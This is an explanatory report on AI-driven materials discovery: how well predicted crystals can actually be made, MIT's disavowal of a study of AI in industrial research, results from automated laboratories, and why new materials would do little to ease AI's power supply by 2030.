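In a more direct test, a University of Florida group chose 34 predicted compounds from three large public databases and tried to make each one by melting its ingredients together with an electric arc. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight formed an ordered crystal, although two of these had a different structure from the most stable one predicted. Other researchers had already reported three of the eight, and only three were entirely new. In most of the failures,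 the elements either mixed at random or separated into several substances.

The 24% success rate comes from 34 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 40%. Rates also vary widely with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood family, and another that tried 15 sulphides and selenides and made none. Of the 31 Florida targets that appear in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

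Simple filters might help considerably. Eleven of the 34 targets were below the hull in one of the databases, had a low predicted chance of disorder, and passed a calculation that tested whether their atoms would hold their positions. All eight successes were among those 11. But the researchers found this combination of filters after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new targets.

### The study that MIT disavowed

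In late 2024, a study seemed to show that AI was already speeding up materials research, from discovery to finished products. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) claimed that a large US company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

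In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) includes a statement from Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists thanked in the paper. They said nobody should rely on the paper's findings, and worried that it was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

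The paper had seemed valuable because it appeared to follow real scientists, chosen at random, from discovery to product. None of the evidence from GNoME, MatterGen or the A-Lab does that. A forecaster should check whether an estimate of faster research depends on the paper's figures, particularly if it dates from the six months before MIT's statement. The withdrawal shows only that this study provides no evidence of an effect of AI on industrial research, not that there is no effect.

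### Results from automated laboratories in 2026

Automated laboratories have made the most progress with materials that chemists already know how to make. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) let AI agents run 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. The agents proposed explanations and tried to disprove them by testing conditions they expected to fail. The agents found the best films grew at 650–690°C.

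The A-Lab's researchers have built a second system to handle materials that air would damage. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026) describes how the system makes lithium conductors and measures their electrical behaviour, though people still do part of the testing.

PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, took 12 hours to find recipes for brighter lead-free versions of tiny light-emitting crystals, according to StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026). *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that a related system, Rainbow, ran 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting crystals and then made them in batches 30 times as large.

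Northwestern University's *Megalibraries in pole position for autonomous discovery over self-driving labs* (2026) promotes a different approach, in which researchers test thousands of chemical combinations at once. Northwestern researchers used it to find a promising material that generates electricity when squeezed.

| System | Most advanced result | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 381,000 crystals on the hull | Prediction |
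| MatterGen | One compound, close to a known one | Synthesis and one property measurement |
| A-Lab | 36 of 57 targets, by its researchers' count | Synthesis |
| Takahara's agents | Better films of a known battery material | Synthesis |
| A-Lab's second system | Lithium conductors with electrical tests | Early tests of usefulness |
| PoLARIS | Brighter lead-free crystals | Early tests of usefulness |
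| Northwestern's megalibraries | A candidate for generating electricity | Early tests of usefulness |
| Rainbow | Light-emitting crystals in batches 30 times as large | Early tests of usefulness and a small step in scale |

None of these results reached factory production. New companies are also entering the field. Radical AI, founded in New York in 2024, was building an automated laboratory in January 2026, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

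*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) finds that automation has not considerably changed the overall rate at which researchers make and discover materials so far. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) notes that synthesis is particularly difficult to automate when it requires high temperatures or many steps.

### Could new materials ease AI's own shortages?

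Chips offer the largest potential gain, because a data centre with a fixed power supply can compute more if its chips do more calculation per watt. But calculation per watt already improves by about 40% a year, and chipmakers have long relied on new materials to achieve this. A new material is therefore more likely to keep the trend going than to speed it up. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) uses MatterGen to propose crystals of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen for future chips.

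Better power electronics would waste less electricity between the grid and the chip, but the most efficient sites have little left to gain outside the servers. Eliminating Google's 9% overhead for cooling and power conversion would free only about 8% of its sites' power. Less efficient sites could gain more.

For solar power, the main hope is perovskites, a family of crystals that could make panels cheaper and more compact. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* says that researchers have made less than 0.01% of the possible perovskites, and that the difficulty is finding one that is stable and easy to manufacture. An automated laboratory called SPINBOT has made perovskite solar cells with an efficiency above 23%, according to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, but a panel also has to survive outdoors for decades. Cheaper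 panels would help data centres that generate their own power, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for a grid connection.

New magnets would help least, because a shortage of magnets isn't what keeps data centres waiting for power. Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to design strong magnets from elements with less risky supply chains, and *DiffCrysGen* (2025) proposes magnets without rare-earth elements. These magnets could make wind turbines and electric motors less dependent on a few suppliers, but so far both sets of designs rest on calculations.

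Lithium-ion batteries can already cover cuts in grid power and store solar power overnight, so a new battery material would help only by making them cheaper, safer or longer-lasting. If batteries account for 40% of the cost of off-grid solar power in West Texas and a new material made them 30% cheaper, the price of that power would fall by 12%, from 27 cents per kWh to about 24. That would still be more than four times the price of grid power in Houston.

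### A battery material found in 2026

New energy technologies have historically taken decades to reach the market. The IEA looked at inventions including the internal combustion engine, air conditioning, solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, and found that they took an average of more than 30 years to go from invention to first sale and another 20 to reach the mass market. At that pace, something invented in 2026 would first go on sale after 2056 and become common after 2076.

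A new ingredient for an existing type of product should take much less time, because the factories, customers and safety tests already exist. Suppose that in December 2026 a laboratory finds a better solid electrolyte, the part of a solid-state battery that carries lithium ions between the electrodes. This example treats 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries a year as meaningful production capacity. A year's output could supply 5 GW for four hours, and 5 GW is 20–25% of the battery power that the IEA expects data centres to have by 2030.

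The durations in the table are assumptions. The faster schedule assumes that AI shortens every step and that the manufacturer can convert an existing factory.

| Step | Ordinary schedule | Fast schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Build small cells and test how long they last | 2 years | 1 year |
| Build full-size cells on a trial production line | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Build or convert a factory | 2 years | 1.5 years |
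| Increase output to 20 GWh a year | 2 years | 1 year |
| Meaningful capacity | End of 2035 | End of 2031 |

Even on the fast schedule, the batteries would not be ready by 2030, and finding the electrolyte six months earlier would bring them forward by only six months. A forecast of AI's power supply for 2030 should therefore count a new battery material only if companies were already testing it on production lines in 2026.

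Battery testing shows why the later steps take so long. A battery that charges and discharges once a day for ten years goes through 3,650 cycles. At two hours per cycle, a laboratory would need 7,300 hours, or about ten months, to run that many. Manufacturers may have to repeat the test whenever they change the design, and faster cycling doesn't reproduce all the slow chemical changes that happen over ten years.

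### Can AI shorten testing and manufacturing?

Optimists reply that AI can help with much more than finding the material. If software could predict a battery's lifetime from the first tenth of its cycles, the ten-month test would take one month. The IEA points out that a large battery factory can produce 10 billion data points a day, which AI could use to find faults and reduce the cost and risk of new chemistries. Automated laboratories can also look for recipes that suit a factory because they use cheaper ingredients or lower temperatures. The A-Lab already makes several grams at a time, enough to build test devices.

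This is a good argument for something like the fast schedule, which cuts four years from the ordinary one, but a less convincing argument for a much faster one. In a 2024 commentary, the IEA estimated that identifying a new energy material by computer is less than half of the task and that the rest can take years or decades. Companies must also pay for trial production before they know whether the product will sell, and many projects fail at that point for lack of money. The IEA's *Promising new technologies face market uncertainty in pivotal moment* reports that public spending on energy research in IEA member countries, as a share of the economy, is less than half what it was in the early 1980s.

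AI might save more time by searching materials that people already make. Cheetham and Seshadri found in earlier work that most major breakthroughs came from exploring known compounds. If a manufacturer already sells a compound for another purpose, a battery company can skip much of the work of learning to produce it. Automated laboratories are well suited to testing known compounds for new uses, which also avoids the disputes over novelty.

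Prediction is the step that depends most on computing, but researchers already have far more predictions than they can test. As with drugs, a compute shortage would therefore slow discovery mainly by delaying more capable AI agents, which could plan experiments and interpret the results. Agents already do some of this work. Di Gianluca and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to help write their analysis code, fit X-ray data and search the literature, but people still chose the final interpretation of each sample.
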